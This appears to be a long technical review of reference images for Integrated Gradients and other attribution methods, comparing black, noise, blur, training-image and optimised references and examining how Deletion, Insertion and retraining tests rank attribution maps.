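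Black also suits questions about brightness, such as how much the lit windows in a night scene contribute to the label. Researchers comparing a new method with published results need to use the same reference as those results, even if it has faults.

These are special cases, and earlier comparisons give little support for zero as a general default. Morasso and colleagues cite work in which a zero reference gave poor and unreliable results, while a mean image and channel means did better. In another study they review, none of the references was the best choice for the task.

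### Testing whether black is neutral

Running a black image through a network is an easy way to test whether it is neutral. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, did this with VGG19, an older convolutional network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes. They reasoned that a reference should represent no class in particular, so the network should give each class a probability of 0.001. Instead, it gave "matchstick" 0.076, "nematode" 0.057 and "digital clock" 0.03, while the lowest probability was 0.00001. (The paper also gives 0.76 as the top of the range, apparently a misprint for 0.076.) People often photograph all three against a dark background, which may be why they ranked highest, though the paper doesn't explain the result.

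How much this matters depends on which output the method explains. Even 0.076 is fairly close to zero, so for probabilities, black roughly passes the test that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The imbalance is much larger in logits, where matchstick is about 4.3 above a class with probability 0.001 and about 9 above the least likely class. A map that explains the matchstick logit would leave this advantage out of its total.

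Lerma and Lucas then looked for an image near black that was neutral to the network, adjusting the pixel values of a black image to reduce a weighted sum of two penalties. These were the largest gap between any class probability and the neutral value of 0.001 (weight 0.9) and the mean squared difference from black (weight 0.1), which kept the image close to black. The result still looked black, with pixel values from −5.0 to 5.25 on the scale from 0 to 255. Its class probabilities lay between 0.0001 and 0.0036, so the highest was less than four times the neutral value, down from 76 times.

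Both images would look black and empty to a person, but the network's top probability is about twenty times higher for one than for the other. People therefore can't judge whether a reference is neutral by looking at it, which weakens the part of the 2017 argument that relies on what people see as an absence of signal.

Some of the corrected image's values are below zero, so it is no longer strictly a valid picture. It is also made in the same way as an adversarial example, by a tiny, carefully designed change that alters the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against such references, because a low score achieved in this way does not mean that the image is free of signal. The optimisation may have made the probabilities even by balancing evidence for and against each class.

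Lerma and Lucas show the correction's effect on only one explanation, for a photograph of a set of picks. They used their own method, RSI-Grad-CAM, which follows the same kind of path as IG but collects gradients in a hidden layer and produces a coarse heatmap of regions. The heatmaps before and after the correction were almost identical, though one was slightly sharper. A single image and a coarse map can't rule out larger changes in pixel-level attributions. But the correction moved each pixel of the reference by only about 2% of the brightness range, so dark pixels, such as those in a dark lesion, would still be close to their reference values and get little credit.

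## Whether an image that looks empty is empty to the model

Lerma and Lucas tested one colour on one network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Agustin Picard and colleagues tested eleven references on a convolutional network and nine on a vision transformer. They were studying the tests researchers use to rank attribution methods. Those tests also replace pixels with a reference, so a reference that isn't empty to the network can distort the rankings as well as the attribution maps.

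### Scoring a map by deleting and inserting pixels

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real network, so researchers have to test maps indirectly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced Deletion and Insertion, now the two most popular tests. They avoid grading maps against outlines drawn by people, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower for highlighting the road.

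Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with the reference, run the network on the result, and record the score of the original class.
3. Continue down the ranking until only the reference is left.
4. Plot the score against the share of pixels replaced, and take the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a good map ranks the decisive pixels near the top, so the score falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from the reference image and restores the photograph's pixels, highest-ranked first. A good map then makes the score rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

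Petsiuk and colleagues already knew that the replacement could add evidence. They warn that if the first region to appear on a plain canvas is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore started Insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, which avoids sharp edges and gave every method a higher score. For Deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still describes the tests with these two choices.

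### How the ranking changes with the reference

Picard and colleagues kept the attribution maps fixed and changed only the reference in the test. They used 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with eleven references:

- a single colour: zero (black or grey, depending on how the network's inputs are scaled), the dataset's mean or median colour, the photograph's own mean colour, or a random colour
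- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the photograph's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the photograph with its wave patterns scrambled, in either their strengths or their positions

The Deletion ranking depended so heavily on the reference that someone could pick a reference to favour a particular method. The Insertion ranking was much more stable. On the vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations and nine references, Deletion was as unreliable as before and Insertion was slightly unstable too.

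The two tests can also contradict each other when they share a reference. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, scored a range of methods on 3,000 ImageNet images per network, using zeros as the replacement. On ResNet50, IG had the best Deletion score (0.065) and the worst Insertion score (0.154). Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap, scored 0.139 on Deletion and 0.563 on Insertion. A likely reason is that IG tends to produce scattered dots. Replacing scattered pixels spoils a photograph quickly, but putting them back on a blank image doesn't restore any recognisable part. Paul Novello, Thomas Fel and David Vigouroux noticed a similar pattern in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), where sharper maps did better on Deletion and more spread-out maps did better on Insertion.

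### The same problem in a linear model

Picard and colleagues prove that this instability occurs even in linear models, so it does not require the complexity of a deep network. If the test replaces pixels with zeros, gradient times input, IG with a zero reference, Occlusion and RISE get the best possible Deletion score. RISE, a 2018 attribution method, covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the best score goes to Saliency, which is the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

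For the model F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, the input (0.1, 1) has a score of 1.3. Gradient times input gives (0.3, 1), which ranks the second pixel higher, while Saliency gives (3, 1), which ranks the first pixel higher. SmoothGrad agrees with Saliency because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

When zeros replace the removed pixels, removing the second pixel first lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.3 and then to 0. Removing the first pixel first lowers it to 1.0 and then to 0. The recorded scores sum to 0.3 for the first order and 1.0 for the second, so gradient times input performs better.

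If the test instead lowers each pixel by a random amount between 0 and 1, the average change is 0.5. The output then drops by 1.5 on average for the first pixel, which has a weight of 3, and by 0.5 for the second, which has a weight of 1. The pixels' original values no longer affect these drops. Starting with the first pixel gives average outputs of −0.2 and then −0.7, while starting with the second gives 0.8 and then −0.7, so Saliency scores better.

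The example lowers the pixel values because the published proof contains a sign error. The proof adds positive noise, which raises the score in this model. Changing the first pixel would raise the score to 2.8 and changing the second only to 1.8, so Saliency would have the worse Deletion score. The result holds if the test subtracts the noise or measures the size of the change regardless of direction. The main point doesn't depend on the sign, because the effect of added noise depends only on a pixel's weight, while the effect of replacing the pixel with zero depends on its weight times its value.

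The experiments replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, as the proof did. In a linear model, replacing pixel i with a value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the attribution IG gives that pixel with reference r. Each replacement value therefore gives the best score to the IG map that used it as the reference.

Deletion with a black replacement also can't reveal the main weakness of a black reference. If a map gives no credit to a black camera, it should score worse for leaving the camera until last. But painting a black pixel black changes nothing, so the test can't show that the pixel mattered.

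### Removing information without leaving the training data

According to Picard and colleagues, a reference should remove as much semantic information as possible from the region it covers while keeping the resulting image close to the network's training data. If the image is too different from that data, the score might fall for that reason alone.

Removal is measured here by how far the logits fall across the dataset as the reference gradually replaces the image, with lower logits counted as less information. This measure is rough because a reference that lowered every logit by the same amount would appear to remove information without changing any of the probabilities.

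They measure closeness to the training data with Deep-kNN, an existing OOD detector. It takes the output of the network's penultimate layer, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and finds its distance to the nearest output from a training image. The larger the distance, the more unusual the image is to this particular network. A distance between raw pixels would be a poor measure of how the network represents the image.

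None of the existing references did well at both removing information from the images and keeping them close to the training data. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

Given whole reference images, the ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for most of them, including many that look blank to people. This effect is stronger than the one Lerma and Lucas found for a black image on VGG19. It matters for both tests because Insertion starts from the pure reference and Deletion ends with it.

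The distance measure may also explain why Insertion looked so stable. Whichever reference the test uses, Insertion begins with an image unlike anything in the training set, and the methods that do best are those that move away from such unfamiliar images in the fewest steps. According to Picard and colleagues, about 80% of the Insertion score comes from OOD images, while most of the Deletion score comes from images close to the training data. The 80% appears to be partly a cut-off they chose, since they marked the steps in which 80% of the score builds up and then measured how unusual the images in those steps were. The contrast between the tests doesn't depend on the exact figure. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux had preferred Deletion for the same reason in 2022, since it begins at the real photograph and Insertion begins far from it.

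Zhang and McMillan show that a high Insertion score can be very misleading. They optimised masks directly for Insertion and reached 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.566 for the best existing methods. They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the network's prediction for the original photograph. The existing methods they report on for this test kept 36% to 46% of their Insertion score, while the optimised masks kept 79% to 82%. Their high scores therefore came largely from features that had played little part in the original prediction.

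They also repeated the optimisation with an all-black image in place of the photograph. The masks still produced the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of targets on convolutional networks, and for 99.5% on a vision transformer. Because a black image has no content to reveal, the evidence for the class had to come from the pattern of the mask, as with the oval that turns into a balloon. Developers of attribution methods have an incentive to exploit such weaknesses, knowingly or not. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports that DiffIG's developers trained part of this recent method on the same metric they used to evaluate it.

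### An image with no features

If a blank-looking image can contain evidence, one option is to search for an image that gives the network none. Picard and colleagues look for one that makes every output of the penultimate layer zero, so the last layer's output depends only on its biases.

They borrow the search method from feature visualisation, which normally creates images that activate some part of a network as strongly as possible. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. The search fixes the strengths at their average over the dataset, so that coarse and fine detail occur in natural proportions, and adjusts only the positions (φ):

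φ* = the φ that minimises ‖h(image with strengths r and positions φ)‖²

Here h is the penultimate layer's output and r holds the fixed strengths. The researchers ran this search for nine networks and got very different images depending on the architecture, training data and data augmentation, so an image that is empty to one network may not be empty to another.

The optimised image gave a better trade-off than the existing references, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. But the two measures used to judge it also guided its design. Setting the features to zero reduces the logits to the biases, so a good removal score is almost guaranteed. A good distance score is less certain. The distance from the zero vector to a training image's feature vector is that vector's norm, so the score equals the smallest norm in the training set. This score is reassuring only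 if it is small compared with the usual distance between neighbouring images.

Both arguments also apply only to the complete reference image. Halfway through Deletion, the network receives half a photograph and half an optimised pattern, and the pattern's half isn't guaranteed to contribute zero. The researchers measured these mixtures, and the improvement in the trade-off is based on those measurements. But a better trade-off doesn't show whether Deletion now ranks attribution methods correctly.

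Feature visualisation may also fail to find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge, though they point out that their image beat the alternatives. Users can check for this by running the image through the network and measuring how far the features are from zero. It also helps to check the class probabilities, because the biases may favour some classes even when the features are exactly zero.

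*DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, uses the simpler rule of selecting the reference that disturbs the model's performance least, which for images was generally the mean. This helps to avoid strange inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the original content is removed, because a replacement that left the content untouched would satisfy the rule perfectly.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

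Generative models offer another way to keep images realistic. Inpainting removes a region and fills it with content that fits the surroundings. Picard and colleagues reject it for these tests because it can give a correct map a poor score. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the test deletes the snow first. The rest of the image still shows a dog outdoors in winter, so the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, and the husky score barely changes. When the test later removes the dog, the inpainting model may fill that space with snow as well, which adds evidence for "husky".

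In another example, one map selects pixels at random and the other in a more structured way. The inpainting model rebuilds nearly the same picture from both, so the maps get nearly the same Deletion score. These examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff viewed inpainting more favourably in an earlier paper, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024). They removed patches in random order and averaged the probability that the network still gave to the original class. They considered a replacement reliable if this average was high, because the network could evidently still use the rest of the photograph. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, scored highest. On a vision transformer, its effect closely resembled that of dropping the patches altogether.

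Patches from random training photographs did badly because the combined image was unrealistic, even though every pixel in the patches was natural. The network received contradictory content, such as half a dog and half a ship, and could no longer use the remaining half of the original image.

The disagreement about inpainting is about what a high score after random removal means. The network may be making good use of the remaining half of the photograph, as Blücher and colleagues suppose, or the inpainting model may have put the missing evidence back, as with the snow. The score is the same in both cases. Inpainting does suit the narrower question of what a region adds to the evidence around it. If the rest of the picture makes the snow obvious, a snowy region may add very little, even for a classifier that relies on snow.

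Blücher and colleagues also found that training can change how a network responds to the same replacement. They compared two versions of ResNet50. The standard version became unreliable when patches of the mean colour covered much of the image. The other was trained with a more elaborate procedure that used heavily altered images, and it confidently recognised the original class even when most of the picture was missing. It had apparently learned to ignore plain patches, so a grey square was nearly empty to this network but not to the standard one.

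### Combining the two removal orders

The 2024 paper's main aim was to make the rankings agree. The researchers combined five kinds of replacement, four patch sizes and two networks into 40 versions of the test, and ran them on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. (Removing the least important first produces the same images as Insertion, in reverse order, if both use the same reference.) The type of replacement caused more variation in reliability than patch size, network or patch shape.

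Their solution, the symmetric relevance gain, subtracts one area from the other:

gain = area when removing the least important first − area when removing the most important first

Suppose a harsh replacement gives areas of 0.6 and 0.1, and a gentle one gives 0.85 and 0.35. The gain, which is the difference between the two areas, is 0.5 in both cases, although the second area alone makes the map look much worse under the gentle replacement. A random map scores about zero because the two orders are equally good for it. With this measure, the 40 versions produced only seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the rankings.

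Picard and colleagues tried the same measure with twelve attribution methods and ten references, and the ranking still changed with the reference. They suggest that the earlier study lacked references that remove a lot of information. The two-pixel model above gives another reason. With zeros, the map from gradient times input has a gain of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the Saliency map has −0.7. When the test lowers the pixels by random amounts, Saliency has a gain of 1.0 and gradient times input has −1.0. Subtraction corrects for scores that are generally high or low, but not for a replacement that changes which pixel matters more.

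A method has an advantage when the test's replacement matches the method's own reference, though the advantage may be modest. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values, which average a patch's contribution over many combinations of other patches, with several kinds of replacement. On a test that used a simple form of inpainting, the gain was 0.47 when the Shapley values used the same inpainting and 0.40 when they used the mean colour. The mean-colour version still did better than LRP (0.35) and IG with a zero reference (0.23).

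In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne generalise the subtraction by comparing any quality score for a map with the score for the same map in reverse order. They show that this is an efficient way to check whether a map is better than most possible maps. On data with ten features, this comparison was about as informative as comparing the map with six random ones. It helps researchers interpret a score once the test is fixed, but they still have to choose the replacement.

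Recent papers use more than one reference image. *MambaLIFT* (2026) names the mean colour as its main replacement in advance and repeats the test with a blurred one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred references. Naming the replacement in advance at least prevents researchers from picking the one that suits their method. Averaging can hide how much the results depend on the reference, since a method that ranks first with black and last with blur may have the same average as one that ranks in the middle with every reference.

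### Retraining the network on altered images

Another approach is to make the altered images familiar to the network. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, researchers remove the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest from every training image, train a new network on the results, and measure its accuracy. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after random removal. The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though a computationally demanding one, because each fraction of pixels removed requires a complete training run.

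However, many respected methods did no better than random removal, which was puzzling. In the 2026 conference paper *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace this largely to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so those with strongly negative values remain, and these often lie on the object. Suppose a feature raises the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for a similar bird by 3. The feature can lower the probability of "kite" and get a negative attribution, but a new network can still learn a lot from it about which bird is in the picture.

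One proposed test keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy means a better map. It replaces full retraining with an adjustment of the last layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, which makes the test about 100 times faster. A companion test removes pixels in order of the size of their attribution, regardless of sign. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves on ImageNet, where higher is better.

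| Method | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| IG | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| IG with noise added along the path | 30.07 | 30.05 |

IG did well on the ResNet50 but was barely better than random on the Swin transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the path may run through a long flat stretch, or that the effects of different pixels may cancel out along it. For F = (x₁ − x₂)², with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient is zero everywhere on the straight path, so IG assigns zero to both x₁ and x₂, although changing either one alone would change the output. Noise moves the path off this line, which may be why it helped so much.

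Retraining deals with unfamiliar images but lets information leak in a new way. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Yao Rong and colleagues distinguish the information in the remaining pixel values from that in the mask. If an attribution map is so precise that the test cuts out a bird along its outline, the hole is bird-shaped, and a network trained on thousands of such holes can learn to recognise them.

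Retraining doesn't settle the choice of reference either. Cai and colleagues use IG's own reference as the replacement value because they hold that a map is meaningful only relative to its reference. This is consistent, but it may favour IG over the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which have no reference to match. Their reasoning is also partly circular, because they treat IG's first place in their smaller experiments, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a third dataset, as a sign that the new test works, when theory had led them to expect that result. The Swin result is stronger evidence that the test can detect a bad map, since IG did poorly there even with the matching replacement.

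## White, noisy, blurred and averaged reference images

A program can produce reference images other than black without any search or training. The table lists the common alternatives and the number of gradient evaluations each needs for one attribution map, assuming 100 steps along each path.

| Reference | What "absent" means | What gets little or no credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | As bright as possible | White pixels | 100 |
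| Mid-grey or mean colour | Of average brightness | Pixels of that grey | 100 |
| Black and white, averaged | At either extreme | Often mid-grey pixels | 200 |
| Noise, one draw | Any value at all | A random scatter of pixels | 100 |
| Noise, 16 draws averaged | Any value at all | Often mid-grey pixels | 1,600 |
| Most distant valid image | As different as possible | No pixel by construction | 100 |
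| Blurred copy | Without fine detail | Smooth areas | 100 and one blur |
| Progressive blurring (Blur IG) | Without detail at any scale | Areas that blurring barely changes | 100 and a blur at each step |
| Training images (Expected Gradients) | Whatever another photograph has there | Pixels that never vary in the dataset | One per draw, often hundreds |

### Constant colours

A white reference is the opposite of a black one, so a pixel can get a positive attribution only if darkening it raises the score, on average, along the path. This suits images of dark marks on white paper, where white pixels are blank. A mid-grey reference is equally far from black and white pixels, but grey pixels, such as those showing an elephant, get little or no attribution.

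The reference colour can also come from the photograph. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) includes the photograph's median colour and the mean colour of its four corners among its references. Using the corner colour treats background-coloured pixels as absent. That works if the corners don't contain the object, but a polar bear on snow would get almost no credit because it is nearly the same colour as the background.

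The choice of constant can matter a lot. Kim and Lee computed plain IG maps for 500 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet18 and scored them by DiffID, the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. An image of zeros gave 0.156, the channel means gave 0.272 and a blurred copy of the photograph gave 0.304. But Guided IG did best with the channel means, and Kim and Lee's own spectral method did best with zeros, so these scores don't show that one reference is better in general.

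### Black and white together

XRAI, an attribution method from Google (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), computes IG maps from two constant references, one black and one white. It uses these maps to rank overlapping image segments by their attribution per unit of area. A pixel of brightness x is x away from black and 1 − x away from white, so its two distances always add up to 1 and every pixel has the same chance of getting credit. In the paper's example, a black reference alone gives credit to the bright background around a black beetle, and adding the white reference gives credit to the beetle too.

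This argument adds up distances, but attributions have signs and can cancel. The mid-grey pixel in the first section contributed +1.5 compared with black and −1.5 compared with white. These average to zero, which is also its attribution with a mid-grey reference. In any linear model, averaging attributions over several references gives the same result as using the average reference, because the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) is wᵢ(xᵢ − r̄ᵢ), where r̄ᵢ is the average of the reference values. For these models, using both black and white therefore gives the same map as using mid-grey, but takes twice the computation.

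The pair can improve on mid-grey only where the network's gradients differ between the two paths. The gradients differ in the two-pixel example, x₂(1 − x₁) at (0, 1), where the pair gives each pixel 0.5 and mid-grey gives each 0.375.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the references by blurring a photograph and then restoring its highest-ranked pixels. They plotted the network's accuracy against the information in the image, estimated from its compressed file size. The table shows the area under that curve, where higher is better.

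| Map | ResNet50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.527 | 0.576 |
| IG, black and white | 0.579 | 0.634 |
| IG, four random images | 0.636 | 0.638 |
| Plain gradient | 0.532 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.552 | 0.514 |

On the ResNet50, IG with a black reference scored below an edge detector, which ignores the network. Using a black and a white reference together did better than black alone on both networks, and four random images did at least as well as the pair. Kapishnikov and colleagues still preferred the pair because it takes half the computation of four references and gives the same map on every run.

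### Random noise and the most distant image

Uniform noise represents a missing pixel as unknown by giving each pixel a random value from the valid range. In a single draw, some of these values fall close to the real ones, and those pixels get little credit, which leaves speckles in the map. Noise can also add its own structure. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) shows a starfish photograph in which IG with a noise reference marks spots away from the animal. On a retinal photograph, the same method credits a bright patch caused by camera overexposure.

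Averaging over many draws removes most of the speckle. But by the linear argument above, it also moves the map towards the one a mid-grey reference would give, to the extent that the network responds linearly.

The result of using Gaussian noise depends on where the noise is centred. Kavak and Wachinger centre it on mid-grey, with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, and clip values outside the range. About 16% of the channel values are therefore fully dark and another 16% fully bright.

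*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* instead centres the noise on the photograph itself and truncates it to the valid range. Before truncation, the average reference is then the photograph, so in a linear model every attribution averages to zero. What survives in a real network comes from bends in its response. The article points out that this is close to SmoothGrad. (The formula in the article multiplies each gradient by the noise, where the difference between image and reference is minus the noise. The slip would reverse every sign, but the article's maps don't show signs.)

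The most distant valid image sets each channel value to whichever extreme is further from the input's value, so every value differs by at least half the range. In the two-pixel example, this is the reversed pair (1, 0), which gave both pixels 0.5.

Setting each reference pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from the original value, produces a crude negative of the photograph. Its outlines remain intact, so it hardly represents missing content. This method also treats similar greys very differently. A pixel at 0.49 gets a white reference and a difference of −0.51, while a neighbouring pixel at 0.51 gets a black reference and a difference of +0.51. If their gradients are equal, their attributions have opposite signs.

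### Blurred copies

A blurred copy keeps the photograph's broad colours but removes its detail. People find this an intuitive way to represent missing information, but it favours fine detail, because a pixel gets credit only if it differs from its surroundings. Suppose a strip of pixels has brightness 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, and the blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours. The second pixel stays at 0.8 and gets no credit, while the third falls to 0.6 and can get some. A smooth red tomato would get most of its credit along its outline, even if the network relied on the red.

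A weak blur may leave the object recognisable, in which case the reference itself has a high class score.

A related option is to remove only the image's colour. Xu and colleagues used a greyscale copy of a baboon photograph as the reference, and IG concentrated on the animal's pink face and bottom. With a black reference, IG emphasised the light parts of the picture. Each map highlights what its reference lacks, so a greyscale copy helps show the effect of colour but reveals little about shape.

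### Whether Blur IG needs a reference

Xu and colleagues propose Blur IG, which replaces the straight path with a sequence of less and less blurred copies of the photograph. Write L(s) for the photograph blurred with strength s. Then

Blur IGᵢ = ∫ ∂F(L(s))/∂Lᵢ × dLᵢ/ds ds, from the strongest blur to s = 0

At each step, the program multiplies a pixel's gradient by the amount the pixel changes during that step, then it adds up the products from all the steps. Plain IG does the same, except that each pixel changes at a constant rate.

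The case for the blur path rests on scale-space theory, which studies images at successive levels of blur. Gaussian blurring never creates a new bright or dark spot and never strengthens an existing one, so it only destroys features. Under a few further conditions, such as treating all directions alike, the Gaussian is the only blur with this property. Fading to black also creates no new spots, but it can deepen dark ones, and fading to noise can create new ones.

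Blur IG also shows at which scale the evidence appears. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution built up between blur widths of 6 and 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, it built up between 3 and 0 pixels, presumably because telling dog breeds apart requires fine detail.

Xu and colleagues' method still uses a reference, although they say it eliminates one. It removes the need to supply a separate image, but its path starts from a blurred version of the photograph, and they require the maximum blur to be strong enough to leave no information in the image. By completeness, the attributions sum to the score of the photograph minus the score of that blurred image, so the blurred image serves as the reference.

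The user chooses the blurred starting image indirectly, through the maximum blur and the values assumed beyond the photograph's edges. Kavak and Wachinger used a maximum blur width of 50 pixels on images of 224 by 224 and assumed black beyond the edges. At that width, a pixel in the centre takes about 95% of its value from the photograph and a corner pixel only about 25%, so the starting image is a smudge with dark corners. Ever stronger blurring would eventually turn the whole image black, or the photograph's mean colour if the photograph were mirrored beyond its edges.

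Blur IG divides attribution among pixels differently from plain IG with the same blurred reference, but the total is the same. Kavak and Wachinger show that changing the path between two fixed endpoints only moves attribution between pixels. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, changing the path doesn't change the attributions.

A curved path can, however, credit a pixel whose value is the same at the end as at the start. For example, a pixel might start at 0.5, darken to 0.3 as a nearby shadow takes shape, and return to 0.5 in the finished photograph. The straight path would give this pixel zero attribution, but the blur path would give it 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if the gradient were −1 while it darkened and 2 while it brightened.

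Blur IG's measured benefits are uneven. Xu and colleagues compared attribution maps for 9,684 ImageNet photographs with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Blur IG had an AUC of 0.738, against 0.729 for the black and white pair, 0.710 for black and 0.709 for four noise images. On 141 retinal photographs, it again had the highest AUC, by 0.003, but it had the lowest F1 score of the four methods (0.293, against 0.344 for noise), a measure that penalizes both missed lesion pixels and false alarms.

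Myana and colleagues included both Blur IG and IG with a black reference in their tests, which used three ranking measures on six networks. Each did better than the other in nine of the eighteen comparisons. Blur IG took substantially longer per step because of the blurring.

### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients, the method of Erion and colleagues, computes an IG map from each training image and averages the maps. If r is a random training image and α a random number between 0 and 1, then

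EGᵢ = average over r and α of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ

When attributions are averaged over training images used as references, "absent" means "replaced by whatever a typical image has in this position". The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average score of the training images. A pixel gets no attribution from a reference it matches, but different references match different pixels. Only a pixel that is the same in every image, such as one in the black frame around retinal photographs, gets no attribution at all.

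Computing this directly with 100 references and 100 steps each would require 10,000 gradients. Erion and colleagues instead draw a new reference and a new point on its path for every gradient, so 500 gradients sample 500 references. This makes the estimate noisier. In the 2020 article, Expected Gradients converged more slowly than IG with the same number of samples. The user also needs access to the training data, and the images along the paths blend two photographs, unlike anything in that data.

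Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks that used synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients did better on 17, mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 to 3.67. The data were not images, so the result is weak evidence about photographs.

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, doubt that averaging over the training set solves the problems of a uniform reference image. Objects appear in different places in different photographs, so the average photograph often looks uniform too.

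Expected Gradients averages the attribution maps computed from individual training images, rather than averaging the images themselves. Suppose a network's score is (x₁ − x₂)², the squared contrast between two pixels, and the training images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a bright object on the left or the right. Their average is uniform grey, (0.5, 0.5). If the input is the same grey, Integrated Gradients (IG) from the average image gives both pixels zero. IG from either training image gives each pixel −0.5, so the average of the two maps does too. Expected Gradients therefore attributes the fall in score, from 1 for the training images to 0 for the input, to the two pixels, which IG from the average image cannot do.

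In a linear model, however, Shih and colleagues would be right, because averaging the maps gives the same result as averaging the images. How far the objection applies to a real network therefore depends on how much its gradients change between the references and the photograph.

### The comparisons of 2020 and 2026

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared these references on Inception V4, a convolutional network with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet. They computed maps for 1,000 correctly classified images, using 500 samples for each map. In one kind of test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour or with blurred content. In the other, they removed a box around the map's centre of mass, because neighbouring pixels can reveal much of what a single missing pixel contained.

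Training images and uniform noise did better than most references when the test removed single pixels. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also used blurring, which may be because the two matched. In the box test, all the references did about equally well and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because most objects are near the centre.

The three researchers did not name a best reference image, and they warned against choosing one by how convincing its attribution maps look. They trained a network on images of digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label, and it reached over 99% accuracy. Expected Gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but the output of a simple edge detector, which traced the digit, looked more convincing.

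Kavak and Wachinger's comparison of November 2026 is much broader, covering three datasets (ImageNet, pet breeds and flowers), two networks (a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) and nine measures. The table gives averages over the six combinations of dataset and network. Faithfulness correlation measures how closely the summed attributions of random sets of pixels track the drop in output when those pixels are replaced. Class similarity compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class, so a high value means the map barely depends on the class.

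| Method | Nominal steps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 100 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 100 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.530 |
| Expected Gradients, training images | 100 | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.478 |
| IG, one Gaussian noise image | 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
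| IG, 16 Gaussian noise images | 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

Averaging over 16 noise images ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two, but it used 16 times as many steps as most of the other methods. To check whether the extra computation explained the result, Kavak and Wachinger used the same number of steps on 16 different paths from a single noise image. This did worse on average on all nine measures, so varying the reference helped more than varying the path. The results were less clear with fewer steps, where one noise image did better than Expected Gradients on six measures and worse on three.

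The tests may also favour noise because of the replacement they use. *Back to the Baseline* found that Deletion rankings change with the replacement. Kavak and Wachinger chose the dataset's mean colour so that the replacement would not coincide with the black reference. But this colour is close to mid-grey, the centre of their noise, which may give the noise references the advantage of a matching replacement. This can't be the whole explanation, because training images also average out near the mean colour and did less well as references.

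The comparison also doesn't include IG with a plain mid-grey reference, which would show how much of the gain comes from the noise and how much from moving away from black. Another of its results suggests that moving away from black matters. Gradient times input, which has an implicit mid-grey reference because the pixel values run from −1 to 1, beat IG with a black reference on all five measures of faithfulness, using only a single gradient.

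## Reference images computed from the model or the input

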